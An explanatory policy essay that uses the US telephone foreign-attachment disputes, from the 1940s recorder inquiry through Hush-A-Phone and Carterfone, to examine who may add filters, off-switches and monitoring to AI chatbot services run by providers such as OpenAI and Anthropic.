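# Who May Add Filters, Off-Switches and Monitoring to AI Services: The Telephone Attachment Disputes as a Guide

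## What it means to add a control to an AI service run by someone else

The company that offers an AI service, its provider, runs the software on its own computers, and people use it over the internet. An attached control is a filter, off-switch or monitor that someone other than the provider adds to the service. For example, a parent whose fifteen-year-old has an account with the chatbot ChatGPT might want an outside company that specialises in children's safety to screen the conversations and send an alert when something looks wrong, but ChatGPT's provider, OpenAI, offers only its own controls.

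OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT on September 29, 2025, in *Introducing parental controls*, and its help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes how they work now. A parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off functions such as voice or image generation, and keep on a setting that reduces graphic content, sexual or violent roleplay and similar material. If trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, the parent may get a notice that names the type of concern but doesn't include the conversation. The parent cannot read the chats, and OpenAI's support staff will not supply a transcript. Either side can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, the parent gets a message and loses access to the settings and alerts.

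A parent may find these controls too limited. OpenAI's reviewers decide what counts as serious, the content setting is either on or off, and the teenager can end the arrangement. The controls also don't cover any other chatbot the child uses. Outside companies sell products to fill this gap. BrightCanary's *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls* advertises a phone keyboard that scans everything a child types, in ChatGPT and elsewhere, and alerts the parent. BrightCanary argues that parents, not unknown reviewers, should judge what needs a response. The keyboard runs on the phone, so it doesn't need a connection to the ChatGPT account.

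Getting into the account is harder. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit users from sharing their credentials, making the account available to anyone else or extracting output automatically. A family that gives a safety company the password therefore puts the account at risk. The terms also require a parent's permission for anyone under 18 to use the service, so a parent can refuse ChatGPT outright but cannot choose who supervises its use. Safety companies have the same complaint about social media. In *Why Parents Should Know About Sammy’s Law*, Scovell (2026) writes that their tools can access only what each platform allows. The article was written for Bark, which sells such tools and campaigns for a law that would open the platforms to them.

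OpenAI says it shares so little to protect the teenager's privacy. It also notes that some teenagers turn to ChatGPT in hard moments, and a teenager who expects a parent to read every line may stop doing so. *Sammy's Law* (Gardner and Inserra, 2026), a Cato Institute commentary on the bill that Bark supports, similarly argues that monitoring social media may discourage children from confiding in one another about serious matters.

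### Three kinds of control, and who wants them

The parent in this example wants a filter and a monitor. A filter blocks or changes what goes into or comes out of an AI service, as OpenAI's sensitive-content setting does. A monitor records or reports what the service and its users do without blocking anything. The safety notices are a limited example. An off-switch stops a session, a running task or a whole service, and quiet hours work as a scheduled off-switch.

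One product can combine all of these, but they do harm in different ways. A crude filter blocks a homework question about anatomy, and the child notices at once. A monitor changes nothing on the screen, but another company now holds a copy of a private conversation. An off-switch can end one teenager's use for the evening or halt the whole service for everyone who depends on it.

Users and organisations want such controls too. Some users want a control on themselves, and an adult can already name a "Trusted Contact" whom OpenAI may notify if it identifies a serious concern about suicide. Deployers, organisations that use a provider's AI in their own work or product, get much more control than parents, who cannot read a fifteen-year-old's conversations on a private account. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, may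 be able to read, share and remove what their users write, see logs of use and suspend people's access, provided that the organisation obtains the necessary consents. Anthropic, which provides the chatbot Claude, likewise warns in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that an employer may monitor and control an account opened with a work email address.

Researchers want to record what an AI service tells people, often by collecting its answers automatically, so the extraction clause that hampers the safety company also hampers them.

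Public authorities may want to hold a control themselves or secure one for someone else. So far, American legislators have mostly asked providers to build the controls. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes a federal bill that would require family accounts for children under 13 who use chatbots. State legislatures had nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from the technology-policy think tank ITIF. ITIF itself favours time limits, privacy settings and content filters supplied by the platforms.

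*Sammy's Law* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced that March, takes the other route. It would make large social media platforms open a connection to outside safety software registered with the Federal Trade Commission. It would probably not help the parent of the ChatGPT user, because it covers services on which a child can share text, images or video with other users met through the service, and a plain chatbot has no such feature. It also lets a parent appoint the safety company only for a child under 13, so a fifteen-year-old would make the appointment instead of the parent.

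### How people reach a model, and on what terms

In services such as ChatGPT and Claude, the model (the trained program that produces the answers) runs on the provider's servers, and users never hold a copy. People reach it through a client, such as a phone app, web page or programmer's tool, or through an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to use another. OpenAI lets business customers build its services into their own applications through the API and offer those applications to the public. A deployer that does this writes its own client and can put a filter or a log between its users and the model. For someone with an ordinary consumer account, the provider supplies both the client and the servers. Anthropic bars automated access to its consumer services except with an API key or its express permission.

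What an outsider can add depends on the attachment point, the place where the control is installed: the device, the browser, the network, the client, the API or the provider's servers. Bark sells a home network device that lets parents choose which apps and sites are available over their Wi-Fi. It can block a chatbot but can't evaluate a conversation with it. In general, controls closer to the account can make finer distinctions but need more cooperation from the provider.

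An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running software, sending messages, moving files or buying things. Anthropic makes users responsible for every action Claude takes on their behalf. OpenAI does the same for its personal agents, called dots, and also requires users to give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, review what the agent does and watch the accounts it can spend from. Those clauses leave open whether users may bring their own tools to do this. Timing also matters more with an agent than with a chatbot, because the agent may have made a purchase hours before a monitor reports it.

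Private contracts govern all this. The provider writes them, and the user accepts them by using the service. OpenAI may suspend an account if it decides that the user has broken the terms, that the law requires suspension, or that the use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. A user who thinks the suspension is a mistake can appeal to OpenAI's support team. Most disputes that remain go to private arbitration, unless the user opted out within 30 days. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user, and other changes take effect when it posts them. Anthropic's terms let it change or end its services, or a person's access to them, without notice.

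### The telephone company and its tariff

American telephone customers were once in a similar position. For most of the twentieth century, the Bell System, a group of companies under the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), ran most of the country's telephone service. It owned the lines, the exchanges and the telephones in people's homes and offices. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made the telephones, and customers rented them. Anyone who attached a device to their telephone was attaching it to the company's property, and the Bell companies forbade "foreign attachments", meaning any they had not supplied.

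Telephone companies could not set whatever conditions they liked, however, because they were common carriers, businesses that carry messages or goods for the public at large. Congress set out the duties of such carriers in the Communications Act of 1934, which is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*. A carrier must provide service to anyone who reasonably requests it, and it may not discriminate unreasonably between customers. Its charges, practices and regulations are unlawful unless they are "just and reasonable".

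The carrier must also file a tariff with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which the 1934 Act put in charge of interstate telephone service. A tariff is a schedule of prices and the rules that affect them. The public may inspect it, and the carrier may not depart from it for or against any customer. The carrier must give advance notice of any change. The notice period was thirty days until 1976 and is as much as 120 days under the present U.S. Code. The FCC can hold a hearing on a new rule and suspend the rule for up to five months in the meantime. In a hearing on a new or revised charge, the carrier must prove that the charge is just and reasonable. Congress did not extend that requirement to long-standing rules about equipment, so it was less clear who bore the burden of proof when a customer objected to one.

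An AI provider's terms of service resemble a telephone tariff in that the company writes the rules, the customer cannot negotiate them, and the company enforces them by cutting off service. But a telephone customer or the maker of an attachment could complain to a commission that a rule was unreasonable, and could go to court if the commission rejected the complaint. AI providers file no tariffs, and no commission reviews whether their terms are reasonable before users accept them.

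### Harm to others, and who must prove it

One of those complaints produced the standard that later telephone cases built on. In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a cup that snapped on to a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. The judges held that a subscriber may use his telephone in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Public detriment is harm to the network or to other people, as opposed to a drawback that the user accepts for himself. The cup muffled the speaker's voice, which was his own choice, but a device that sent a dangerous current down the line would have been publicly detrimental.

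Telephone lines and AI services raise the same two questions. What harm to others justifies the owner of a shared system in refusing what a user adds to their own end of it, and who must prove that harm?

With AI it is less obvious who the others are. The buyer of a Hush-A-Phone muffled his own voice, but a parent who adds a monitor to a child's account watches someone else, who may not have agreed. Gardner and Inserra, writing about social media, also warn of harm to strangers. They say every new API gives attackers a new way in, and cite Cambridge Analytica, which harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users through Facebook's API, and a breach at T-Mobile that exposed 37 million accounts. They add that software that reads one child's messages also reads those of the children who write back. This second worry applies less to a chatbot, because no other person is writing back, though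 a teenager may well tell it about friends.

It is also not always clear where the user's side ends and the provider's begins. A keyboard on the family's phone is on the family's side, but software that logs in to the child's account and changes its settings works inside the provider's system, even though the account belongs to the child.

The effect of a burden of proof depends largely on what each side may do while the dispute is pending. The appeals court noted in a footnote that the Bell companies could sell their own equipment until the FCC stopped them, while an outsider could sell nothing until the FCC gave permission. It called this inherently unfair and pointed out that the FCC had taken more than four years after oral argument to decide the case. A decade later, the FCC demanded more of AT&T. According to the economic historian Peter Temin, the FCC official Bernard Strassburg insisted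 that AT&T explain exactly how the Carterfone, another outside device, would damage its network, and he would not accept inconvenience to the device's own users as an answer.

Under current AI terms, the provider makes that judgment itself, at least initially. Anthropic forbids conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it, its users or anyone else to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". This is much broader than public detriment, since a company's reputation can suffer without harm to its network or to anyone outside the company.

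### Adding a restriction and removing one

ChatGPT does less for a teenager when a parent sets quiet hours, and more when a parent turns off the sensitive-content setting. OpenAI permits both changes and keeps its other protections for teenagers in place. Tricking a model into ignoring its safety limits also removes a restriction, but OpenAI's terms prohibit it. Attached controls are like quiet hours, because they add a restriction or a means of observation and leave the provider's safeguards in place. A provider can object to the removal of a safeguard on the grounds that it may have been protecting strangers. To object to an added filter, the provider has to identify some other harm, such as one arising from the access the filter needs.

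That access makes the distinction difficult. Under Sammy's Law, the outside software could manage a child's account just as the child can, so it could loosen the privacy settings as easily as tighten them. The bill therefore limits the software to changes that protect the child from harm. Clients for agents pose the same problem, because a programmer can make one that requires permission before every purchase or one that never does.

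Contracts do not always distinguish between adding a restriction and removing one either. OpenAI promises to cover its business customers if a third party claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. It withdraws the promise if the customer disabled or ignored OpenAI's filtering or safety features, which penalizes removing a restriction. But it also withdraws the promise if the claim arises from output that somebody modified or combined with products from outside OpenAI. As worded, that exception could apply to a company that ran the output through a stricter filter of its own.

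## The ban on foreign attachments and the Hush-A-Phone case, 1899 to 1957

The Bell companies had banned outside attachments for 57 years when a federal appeals court limited the ban in 1956. The ban appeared in private contracts with subscribers as early as 1899 (Tran, *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, 2019). In 1913 the companies began putting it in their tariffs for service within a state, and after that they generally included it in every tariff, including interstate ones. Filing the ban in tariffs gave it more force, because American courts treat an approved federal tariff as law, not just as a contract with the customer.

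The usual wording covered any "equipment, apparatus, circuit or device" that the company had not supplied, whether the customer connected it "physically, by induction or otherwise". A device connected by induction uses a coil to pick up the signal from the field around the telephone or the line, so the clause covered devices that never touched the company's wiring. It covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones.

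The FCC quoted several versions of the clause in a 1947 report on telephone recorders. John Roberts (1983), a White House lawyer, cited that report in *Telephone Recording Inquiry*, a memo on whether people may record their own calls. Four Bell companies, all called Chesapeake and Potomac, required written consent for any electrical or mechanical device. If a customer attached one without consent, they could remove it, deny service while it stayed attached, or end the service. The Bell tariff still listed those three penalties in 1968, when FCC commissioner Nicholas Johnson (1968) reprinted it in a decision he wrote for the agency, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*.

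According to Tran, when Bell staff discovered a Hush-A-Phone, they first told the subscriber that it broke the tariff and asked him to remove it. If he refused, they might warn him that he could lose his telephone. Few people would risk that for an accessory, since the Bell System operated about 46 million of the country's 56 million telephones at the end of 1955 (FCC annual report, 1956).

### Why the company wanted control of every part

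AT&T defended the ban by arguing that it was responsible for the whole service. According to Johnson's summary of the argument AT&T made in the 1960s, the telephone companies needed absolute control over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part of the system because they were responsible for establishing, operating and improving it. AT&T predicted that if customers could install their own equipment, responsibility for making each part work would be divided, and outside suppliers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete.

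The point about divided responsibility has some merit. A customer with a bad line calls the telephone company, which may have to send someone to find that the fault is in a device it has never seen. But the argument applies to every device, so no test of a particular product could answer it. Even if a manufacturer showed that his device put no dangerous current on the line and caused no faults, AT&T could still object that it did not control the device.

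In the 1940s the Bell companies also told the FCC that courts and regulators had approved the foreign attachment rules whenever they had considered them, and cited more than a dozen decisions from around the country.

### Recorders and the warning tone

The FCC first examined the ban at length over a monitoring device, the telephone recorder. Recorders of the 1940s amplified a call's electrical signal with vacuum tubes and cut it into a wax cylinder, plastic disk or belt, or stored it on wire. They cost between $280 and $950. The Army's Signal Corps had begun using them in 1938, and at first its switchboard operators told callers about the recording. By 1940 demand was so great that the Corps was fitting recorders to individual telephones, and it stopped telling callers. At the end of the war, three large manufacturers estimated that about 19,000 of their recorders were in use. They had sold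 some 5,700 of these to the Army and Navy and the rest to businesses.

Nearly all of this appeared to break the tariffs. The Bell companies had not enforced the ban during the war because the recorders were helping the war effort. The companies had installed recorders for only two customers, both newspapers. In October 1945 the FCC opened an inquiry to decide what should happen now that the war was over.

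Nobody in the case opposed recorders outright. The Bell companies accepted that businesses had good reasons to use them and did not object to customers supplying their own. But they were concerned about the person at the other end of the line. They argued that recorders endangered the privacy and informality of telephone conversation in a way that nothing had before, and that the FCC should prohibit any recording without "the full knowledge and consent of all parties". The manufacturers replied that telephone calls had never been very private, since people could already listen in on party lines and extension telephones. The Bell companies themselves supplied about 3,600 sets of listening equipment, generally so that a stenographer could take down a call in shorthand. The companies answered that this was a matter of degree.

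They had a better argument here than in most attachment cases. A caller cannot hear that someone is recording him, so he cannot object or choose his words more carefully. The same is true of a teenager whose parent installs a monitor for chatbot conversations without mentioning it.

The parties discussed four ways to give notice:

- An asterisk in the telephone directory could mark subscribers who owned a recorder, as in England and Sweden. That would do nothing for someone who received a call from such a subscriber.
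- A recorded voice could announce every 15 seconds or so that the conversation was being recorded. Each announcement would take about three seconds and interrupt the talk.
- An operator could announce the recorder at the start of the call. The Bell companies wanted this, with every call to or from the line passing through a special switchboard position at an estimated extra cost to the customer of $5 a month. But if a secretary placed the call, the person who eventually came to the telephone might miss the warning.
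- A machine could sound a short tone at regular intervals for as long as the recorder ran.

In its March 1947 report, the FCC chose the tone. It thought the operator plan was so cumbersome and expensive that insisting on it might defeat the purpose of regulating recorders. Representatives of the telephone companies, manufacturers and state regulators attended an engineering conference in April, and the FCC published a specification that November. The tone would last a fifth of a second, have a pitch of 1,400 cycles per second, and be about as loud as ordinary telephone speech. It would recur every 12 to 15 seconds, an interval the FCC later widened to 12 to 18 seconds to make the devices cheaper to build.

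The FCC considered harm to the network separately and found that recorders did not impair the quality of telephone service, but that a bad connection to the line might. Recorders ran on household electricity, and a faulty connection could send voltages down the line that injured people or damaged equipment. The FCC therefore let customers supply the recorder but required the telephone company to supply, install and maintain the connector between it and the line, and none of the parties disagreed. The 1947 report did not require company equipment for recorders that worked by induction, because they were not wired to the line.

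The FCC also required every recorder to have a plug or switch so that the user could disconnect it at will. The Bell companies had argued that the FCC lacked jurisdiction over recorders because a device attached to a telephone would record local calls, which the states regulated, as well as interstate ones. The FCC answered that the plug or switch let users disconnect the recorder for local calls.

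The FCC took longer to settle who could supply the tone device. In November 1947 it said that anyone could, as long as the device met the specification. In December the Bell System asked it to let only the telephone companies supply the device, and in May 1948 the FCC agreed, with one commissioner dissenting. It reasoned that company supply would make the tones more uniform, ensure that people used and maintained the devices, and prevent inferior ones from damaging the service. The order cited no outside device that had failed. The FCC's November 1947 position, that any supplier could meet a published technical standard, was the arrangement that would eventually replace the ban on attachments.

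In its 1947 report, the FCC also criticised the Chesapeake and Potomac tariffs for making everything depend on the company's consent. It wrote that a tariff should be definite enough for a user to learn what he is entitled to "without regard to the whim of the telephone company". This flaw alone would have made the rule unlawful. The FCC also held the other tariffs unlawful insofar as they barred recorders used with a warning.

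The tone protected people less well than the FCC had hoped. Roberts noted in 1983 that the only penalty for recording calls without it was the possible loss of telephone service, and that the FCC had just proposed to abolish the rule as unenforceable. The original orders also did not settle what telephone companies had to do when they made recordings themselves. Nearly twenty years later, the FCC (1967) proposed to forbid them to record conversations between their staff and the public without the tone.

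### The Hush-A-Phone complaint

The next device to test the ban was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup with no electrical parts that enclosed the speaker's mouth to keep the call private and block out room noise. The Hush-A-Phone Corporation had made the cup since 1921. It had sold 125,796 by the end of 1949, but 84,329 of those fitted an older pedestal telephone that had gone out of use. By the FCC's figures, that left 41,467 in service in early 1950. Tran compares this number with more than 35 million Bell telephones. Roughly one telephone in 850 had a Hush-A-Phone.

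The Hush-A-Phone Corporation and its president, Harry Tuttle, filed a complaint with the FCC against AT&T and its associated companies on December 22, 1948, seven months after the final order on recorders. Popular accounts often say, mistakenly, that AT&T sued the company. In one version, an AT&T lawyer on a lunchtime stroll in the late 1940s noticed an advertisement for the cup and set out to crush its maker. Tran found the same mistake in a telecommunications textbook, which says that AT&T sued in 1948.

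AT&T did not need to sue, because the tariff already entitled it to cut off a customer who used the cup, and it had told users and shops that the device was forbidden. Some distributors had already stopped selling it. Tuttle therefore had to start the proceedings, pay for them and keep his business going under the ban until they ended. He asked the FCC to order the Bell companies to stop interfering with his sales and to amend the tariff so that customers could use the cup.

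The Bell companies replied in February 1949 that the FCC had no jurisdiction, citing the same two provisions of the Communications Act as in the recorder case. The FCC held hearings from January 17 to 26, 1950, to examine the cup's effect on telephone service, whether the tariff was reasonable, and how much the public needed the device. In most trades, a manufacturer never has to prove to a regulator that his product is needed, because customers decide for themselves whether to buy it. The FCC later said that it could not measure the need for the Hush-A-Phone.

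In February 1951 the FCC released an initial decision that proposed to dismiss the complaint. Tuttle's side filed objections, as did the chief of the FCC's own Common Carrier Bureau, the division responsible for telephone companies. The commissioners heard oral argument on November 30, 1951, but did not dismiss the complaint in a final decision until December 21, 1955, nearly seven years after Tuttle had filed it.

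### Why the FCC called a muffled voice a public detriment

The FCC sided with Tuttle on physical harm, finding that the cup did not damage the telephone companies' property. The companies' only claim of a physical effect was that the cup was clumsy and unbalanced, so users would more often fail to hang up properly and leave the line engaged. The FCC considered this "largely conjectural" and did not rely on it.

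It relied instead on how the user's voice sounded. The cup made almost no difference to the sound when held loosely, but if the user pressed it against his face for full privacy, the listener heard a lower and somewhat distorted voice. The FCC put the loss of intelligibility at up to 13 decibels. A fall of 13 decibels in a sound signal leaves about one-twentieth of its power, so this was a real drawback for anyone listening on a poor long-distance line. The FCC added that the voice might be harder to recognise, and that some users could not hold the receiver properly against the ear while their mouth was sealed in the cup.

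It concluded from this that the Hush-A-Phone was "deleterious to the telephone system". It accepted that privacy was a significant benefit, weighed that benefit against the "public detriment" of the muffled sound, and decided that the company could reasonably forbid the cup. It thus treated a poor call as poor telephone service, whatever the cause. This view is understandable, since the listener is also a telephone user, has not chosen to hear a muffled voice, and may well blame the company for it.

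The FCC also gave no weight to the cup's ability to keep room noise off the line. It pointed out that customers who wanted a quieter line could get push-to-talk and push-to-listen switches from the telephone companies.

According to Tran, the FCC relied heavily on its recorder decision, which had left the connector under the telephone companies' control, and saw no reason to depart from it. The precedent fitted badly because the FCC had wanted the companies to control the connector in case household current might reach the line through it, and the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup, carried no current. Even in the recorder case, the 1947 report had not required a company connector for a machine that worked without a wire. The FCC kept the general idea that telephone companies should control outside attachments, even though the electrical hazard that had justified it was absent.

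### The appeals court's answer

Tuttle appealed, and on November 8, 1956, three judges of the D.C. Circuit unanimously set the decision aside. Judge David Bazelon wrote the opinion, *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956), in nine short paragraphs.

The FCC had conceded that if the Hush-A-Phone did not impair telephone service, a tariff banning it would not be "just and reasonable", as the Communications Act required. The case therefore depended on what counted as impairment. The FCC had referred to injury to the "telephone system" and to "public detriment", which suggested an effect beyond the conversation in which someone used the cup. But Bazelon found that the FCC had not identified any such effect and had established only that the person on the other end of the line heard the user less well.

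Bazelon then compared the Hush-A-Phone with a cupped hand. The telephone companies did not deny that a subscriber could seek privacy, but said he should do so by cupping his hand between his mouth and the transmitter and speaking quietly. However, the FCC had found that any enclosure around the mouth strengthens the low frequencies and can distort the voice. A cupped hand might even distort it more than the Hush-A-Phone, which had a filter, ducts and holes to let the low frequencies and the breath escape. In both cases the listener heard a muffled voice because the speaker preferred not to be overheard, and nobody "other than the two parties to the conversation" was affected. Bazelon concluded that it was neither just nor reasonable to allow the hand and forbid a device that left the hand free to write.

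This reasoning clarified the test of private benefit without public detriment by establishing that a drawback confined to the subscriber's own conversation is not harm to the public. Tran stresses that the FCC had asked whether the cup impaired telephone service at all, while the court asked whether anyone outside the call was worse off.

The court gave little attention, though, to the person at the other end of the call. He is one of the "two parties", but the subscriber alone decides to use the cup. In the recorder case, which Bazelon did not mention, the FCC had based its whole scheme of warning tones on that person's interests. The two decisions are easier to reconcile in light of what the listener can do about each device. He notices a muffled voice at once and can ask the speaker to take the cup off, or hang up. He cannot respond to a recorder unless he knows it is there. The judges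 did not draw this distinction, but on this reading the Hush-A-Phone test works well for devices whose effects the other party can perceive, and a monitor also needs some form of notice.

Bazelon dealt with the company's rival products in a footnote. He wrote that the telephone companies' ability to supply a switch of their own "would seem to be a poor reason" for ignoring how the Hush-A-Phone helped keep a line quiet. The FCC's approach also raised antitrust questions, which the court did not need to decide. In the same footnote, he remarked that the system was inherently unfair to outside sellers. He tied this to a doubt about the tariff itself, which put the telephone companies in control of Tuttle's business "in the first instance". But he expressly left that question open too, so the court did not hold that a company must allow an attachment while a dispute is pending.

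The court also did not formally say who bears the burden of proof. It reversed because the record contained no finding of injury to the system or the public, and the FCC had already rejected the only claim of physical damage. After the ruling, a regulator could still uphold a ban if it had evidence that a device caused faults on other people's lines, but it could no longer call something a public detriment without finding that the harm reached the public.

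### The 1957 order and the new tariff

The court left it to the FCC to decide how the tariff should change. On February 6, 1957, the FCC ordered the Bell companies to withdraw the ban as it applied to the Hush-A-Phone and to any other harmless device. It listed four kinds of harm that could still justify a prohibition, which Johnson quoted in 1968. A device could not:

- injure the telephone companies' employees;
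- injure their facilities;
- injure the public in its use of their services; or
- impair the operation of the telephone system.

The FCC understood the court to mean that a "blanket prohibition" on harmful and harmless devices alike encroached on the customer's right to make reasonable use of the telephone. A muffled voice no longer justified a ban, nor did the company's wish to control every part of the system. The FCC's *Report of the Federal Communications Commission* (1957) summarized the decision for Congress and the public in one paragraph and recorded that the new tariffs took effect on May 16, 1957.

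AT&T complied as narrowly as it could. The new tariff kept the old sentence that prohibited everything the company had not supplied, and added a paragraph allowing devices that served the customer's "convenience". The first conditions, taken from the FCC's own list, were that a convenience device could not endanger employees or the public, damage equipment or impair the system. But the tariff also excluded any device that involved a "direct electrical connection" to the company's equipment or required a change to it. It also barred devices that recorded both sides of a call, except under the separate rules for recorders, and devices that joined a telephone line to another communications line.

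These additions changed the nature of the rule. Injury to employees is a harm that a device can be tested for. But an electrical connection is a design feature, and the tariff excluded every device that had one, whether or not it was safe. In effect, the blanket prohibition survived for everything that plugged in, and the customer gained a right to cups, shoulder rests and similar accessories. Tran reports that even a device with no electrical connection would have to be proved harmless before the company accepted it, which put the burden of proof back on the outsider.

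On the day the tariff took effect, the FCC said in a public notice that it had "elected to permit" the revisions, and it mentioned the prohibition on connecting other lines. For years afterwards, when people wrote to ask about attachments, the FCC cited the prohibitions without questioning them. AT&T stated in the tariff that it had filed the revisions in compliance with the 1957 order. The FCC rejected that statement in 1968, when it struck down the revised rules.

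## Carterfone and the company-supplied connecting device, 1959 to 1975

AT&T's 1957 tariff barred any device that joined a telephone line to another communications line. In 1959 Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, began selling such a device, the Carterfone, which let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on a telephone. It was useful to oil companies with crews far from any telephone. From 1959 to 1966 his company made about 4,500 Carterfones and sold 3,500 of them to dealers and distributors in the United States and abroad.

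The Carterfone sat at a radio base station, where an operator had an ordinary telephone. Once the operator had both the telephone caller and the radio user on the line, he placed the telephone's handset in a cradle on the device. Speech passed between the handset and the radio equipment as sound and by induction, with no wire joining the two systems. A voice-operated circuit switched the radio to transmit when the telephone caller spoke and back to receive when the caller stopped, so the two took turns speaking. The operator listened through a separate loudspeaker, adjusted the volume and hung up when they had finished.

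The telephone companies told customers that they could lose their service for using a Carterfone. The FCC accepted this reading of the tariff, first in informal rulings and then in a letter of April 1965.

### From an antitrust suit to the FCC

On November 29, 1965, Carter sued AT&T and General Telephone of the Southwest under antitrust law. His lawyers had told him he had no other recourse, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*. The federal court in Texas held that the FCC, as the expert agency, should first decide whether the tariff was lawful, and kept the antitrust questions for later. An appeals court agreed, and the FCC ordered a hearing in October 1966. Carter filed a formal complaint that December, after which the FCC widened the case to include whether the tariff had been unlawful in the past.

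Carter had stronger allies than Harry Tuttle had in the Hush-A-Phone case. Trade associations for the oil industry and for retailers sided with him in the case, while the independent telephone companies and the national association of state regulators backed AT&T. Bernard Strassburg, by then chief of the FCC's Common Carrier Bureau, had been hearing that the attachment ban hampered people who wanted to connect computers by telephone. In an interview in History of Computer Communications' *Computer Inquiry I and the Carterfone*, he recalled using the case as "a vehicle for revisiting the basic policy". His bureau proposed a tariff allowing any attachment that passed the Hush-A-Phone test.

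In August 1967, Chester Naumowicz, the FCC examiner who heard the evidence, found that the Carterfone met a need and had no material adverse effect on the telephone system. The only exception was a single trivial incident, according to a later appeals court opinion, *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (Oakes, 1983). Naumowicz concluded that the telephone companies could not reasonably keep forbidding the device.

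But he defended a general ban on outside connecting devices because he saw a risk of "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network". He also declined to find that the tariff had been unlawful in the past, largely because the telephone companies had not known that the Carterfone was harmless.

### The arguments in the 1968 decision

On June 26, 1968, the commissioners accepted Naumowicz's findings about the Carterfone but rejected his defence of the general ban. Johnson, who wrote their unanimous opinion, responded to fears of harm to the network by noting that nobody had shown the risk to be substantial, and he saw no reason to expect that it would be. The lack of evidence therefore counted against the telephone companies.

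Johnson answered AT&T's argument about divided responsibility by saying that the company had not shown why it needed to forbid harmless devices in order to do its job. He wrote that one supplier did not have to make all the connecting equipment, any more than all the parts of a space probe.

The companies repeated the point when they asked the FCC to reconsider. In the order rejecting their request, which Oakes quotes at length, the FCC said AT&T was assuming that any connection to a private system degraded telephone service by definition, however good the equipment, because AT&T did not control that system. The FCC called this assumption unreasonable. To make faults easier to trace, it suggested having customers notify the telephone company when they installed a connecting device.

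Johnson replied to the fear that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that the companies could improve the network as they liked and revise their technical standards to match. The owner of a device that no longer complied would have to have it rebuilt or stop using it. Johnson regarded this as a risk of owning equipment used on someone else's system. The risk is considerable because the system's owner chooses when to make the change, and the only protection Johnson offered was that the revised standard had to be reasonable. Someone who builds a monitor for an AI service faces the same risk each time the provider changes its software.

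Johnson found the tariff defective mainly because it banned harmless devices as well as harmful ones. He saw no material difference on this point between the Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone. A customer could connect a device as long as it did not adversely affect the telephone company's operations or "the telephone system's utility for others".

The FCC therefore struck down the ban itself instead of making an exception for the Carterfone. An exception would have left every other manufacturer to bring a case like Carter's. The companies objected that the ruling let in a huge number of unexamined devices. They were right that the hearing had tested only one product, but the FCC had not declared the others safe. Johnson wrote that the telephone companies could still prevent the use of devices that actually caused harm and could set reasonable technical standards for connecting devices. He considered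 these powers enough to protect the system fully.

The tariff was also discriminatory. The telephone companies approved their own connecting equipment for the same kind of use, so they could not forbid a harmless device just because someone else supplied it.

Johnson also went further than Naumowicz on whether the tariff had been lawful in the past. He wrote that the companies' ignorance was irrelevant because they had barred the Carterfone "without regard to its effect upon the telephone system". The FCC had let the tariff take effect in 1957 and had cited it for years, but AT&T had written the rule and the FCC had never prescribed it, so the FCC could still find that it had been unlawful from the start. Under this reasoning, a company that bans something before investigating it risks a finding that the ban was never justified.

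The finding about the past mattered to Carter because his antitrust suit was still open. He had asked for $1.35 million. He settled early in 1969 for a reported $375,000 and left his company a little over a year later.

### How AT&T replaced the ban

The decision was due to take effect on July 29, 1968. The telephone companies asked for a delay, warning that customers' devices might have an incalculable effect on the quality and cost of service. Strassburg's bureau did not oppose the delay, but it pointed out that other clauses in the tariff already dealt with this danger. Customers had to correct any equipment that was causing interference or was likely to, and the company could cut off those who broke the conditions of service. The FCC (1968) nevertheless voted four to two to suspend its decision, and later extended the suspension to January 1, 1969. The dissenters complained that the majority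 had not claimed that the companies would suffer irreparable injury. They noted that Tennessee's utility regulator, which supported the delay, had at least admitted that the decision would cost the telephone company revenue.

AT&T used the time to write new tariffs, and the FCC allowed them to take effect on January 1, 1969 (*"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions*, 1968). They reversed the old rule and said that customers' own equipment "may be used", subject to conditions. Strassburg later testified that AT&T had gone well beyond what the Carterfone decision required. A device that worked by sound or induction, as Carter's did, needed no company equipment apart from the telephone itself, though from 1970 it had to meet limits on its signal.

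The conditions were much stricter for anything wired to the line. The customer had to connect it through a protective connecting arrangement, a device that the telephone company supplied, installed and maintained at the customer's expense. The device for data equipment was called a data access arrangement.

The companies also kept control of "network control signaling", the signals that operate the exchanges. These include the signals that start and end a call, the number the caller dials, and the tones for a busy line or a coin dropped into a payphone. An ordinary telephone sends some of these signals, so customers still could not plug their own telephones directly into the line.

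The data access arrangement was a circuit board that came with a separate telephone. It limited the power of the signal that the customer's equipment sent into the network, and it left the control signals to Bell equipment. AT&T later told the court in the Litton case that too strong a signal can cause noise or let one customer hear another's conversation, and that faulty control signals can cause wrong numbers, false busy signals and billing errors. These would all be public detriments in the Hush-A-Phone sense.

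The new tariffs also limited the signals that a customer's equipment could send. The signal reaching the exchange could average no more than about 0.06 milliwatts (12 decibels below one milliwatt) over any three seconds. Stricter limits applied to frequencies above the voice range. A device could not send a signal that lay entirely between 2,450 and 2,750 cycles per second, a range that included a tone the long-distance network used for control.

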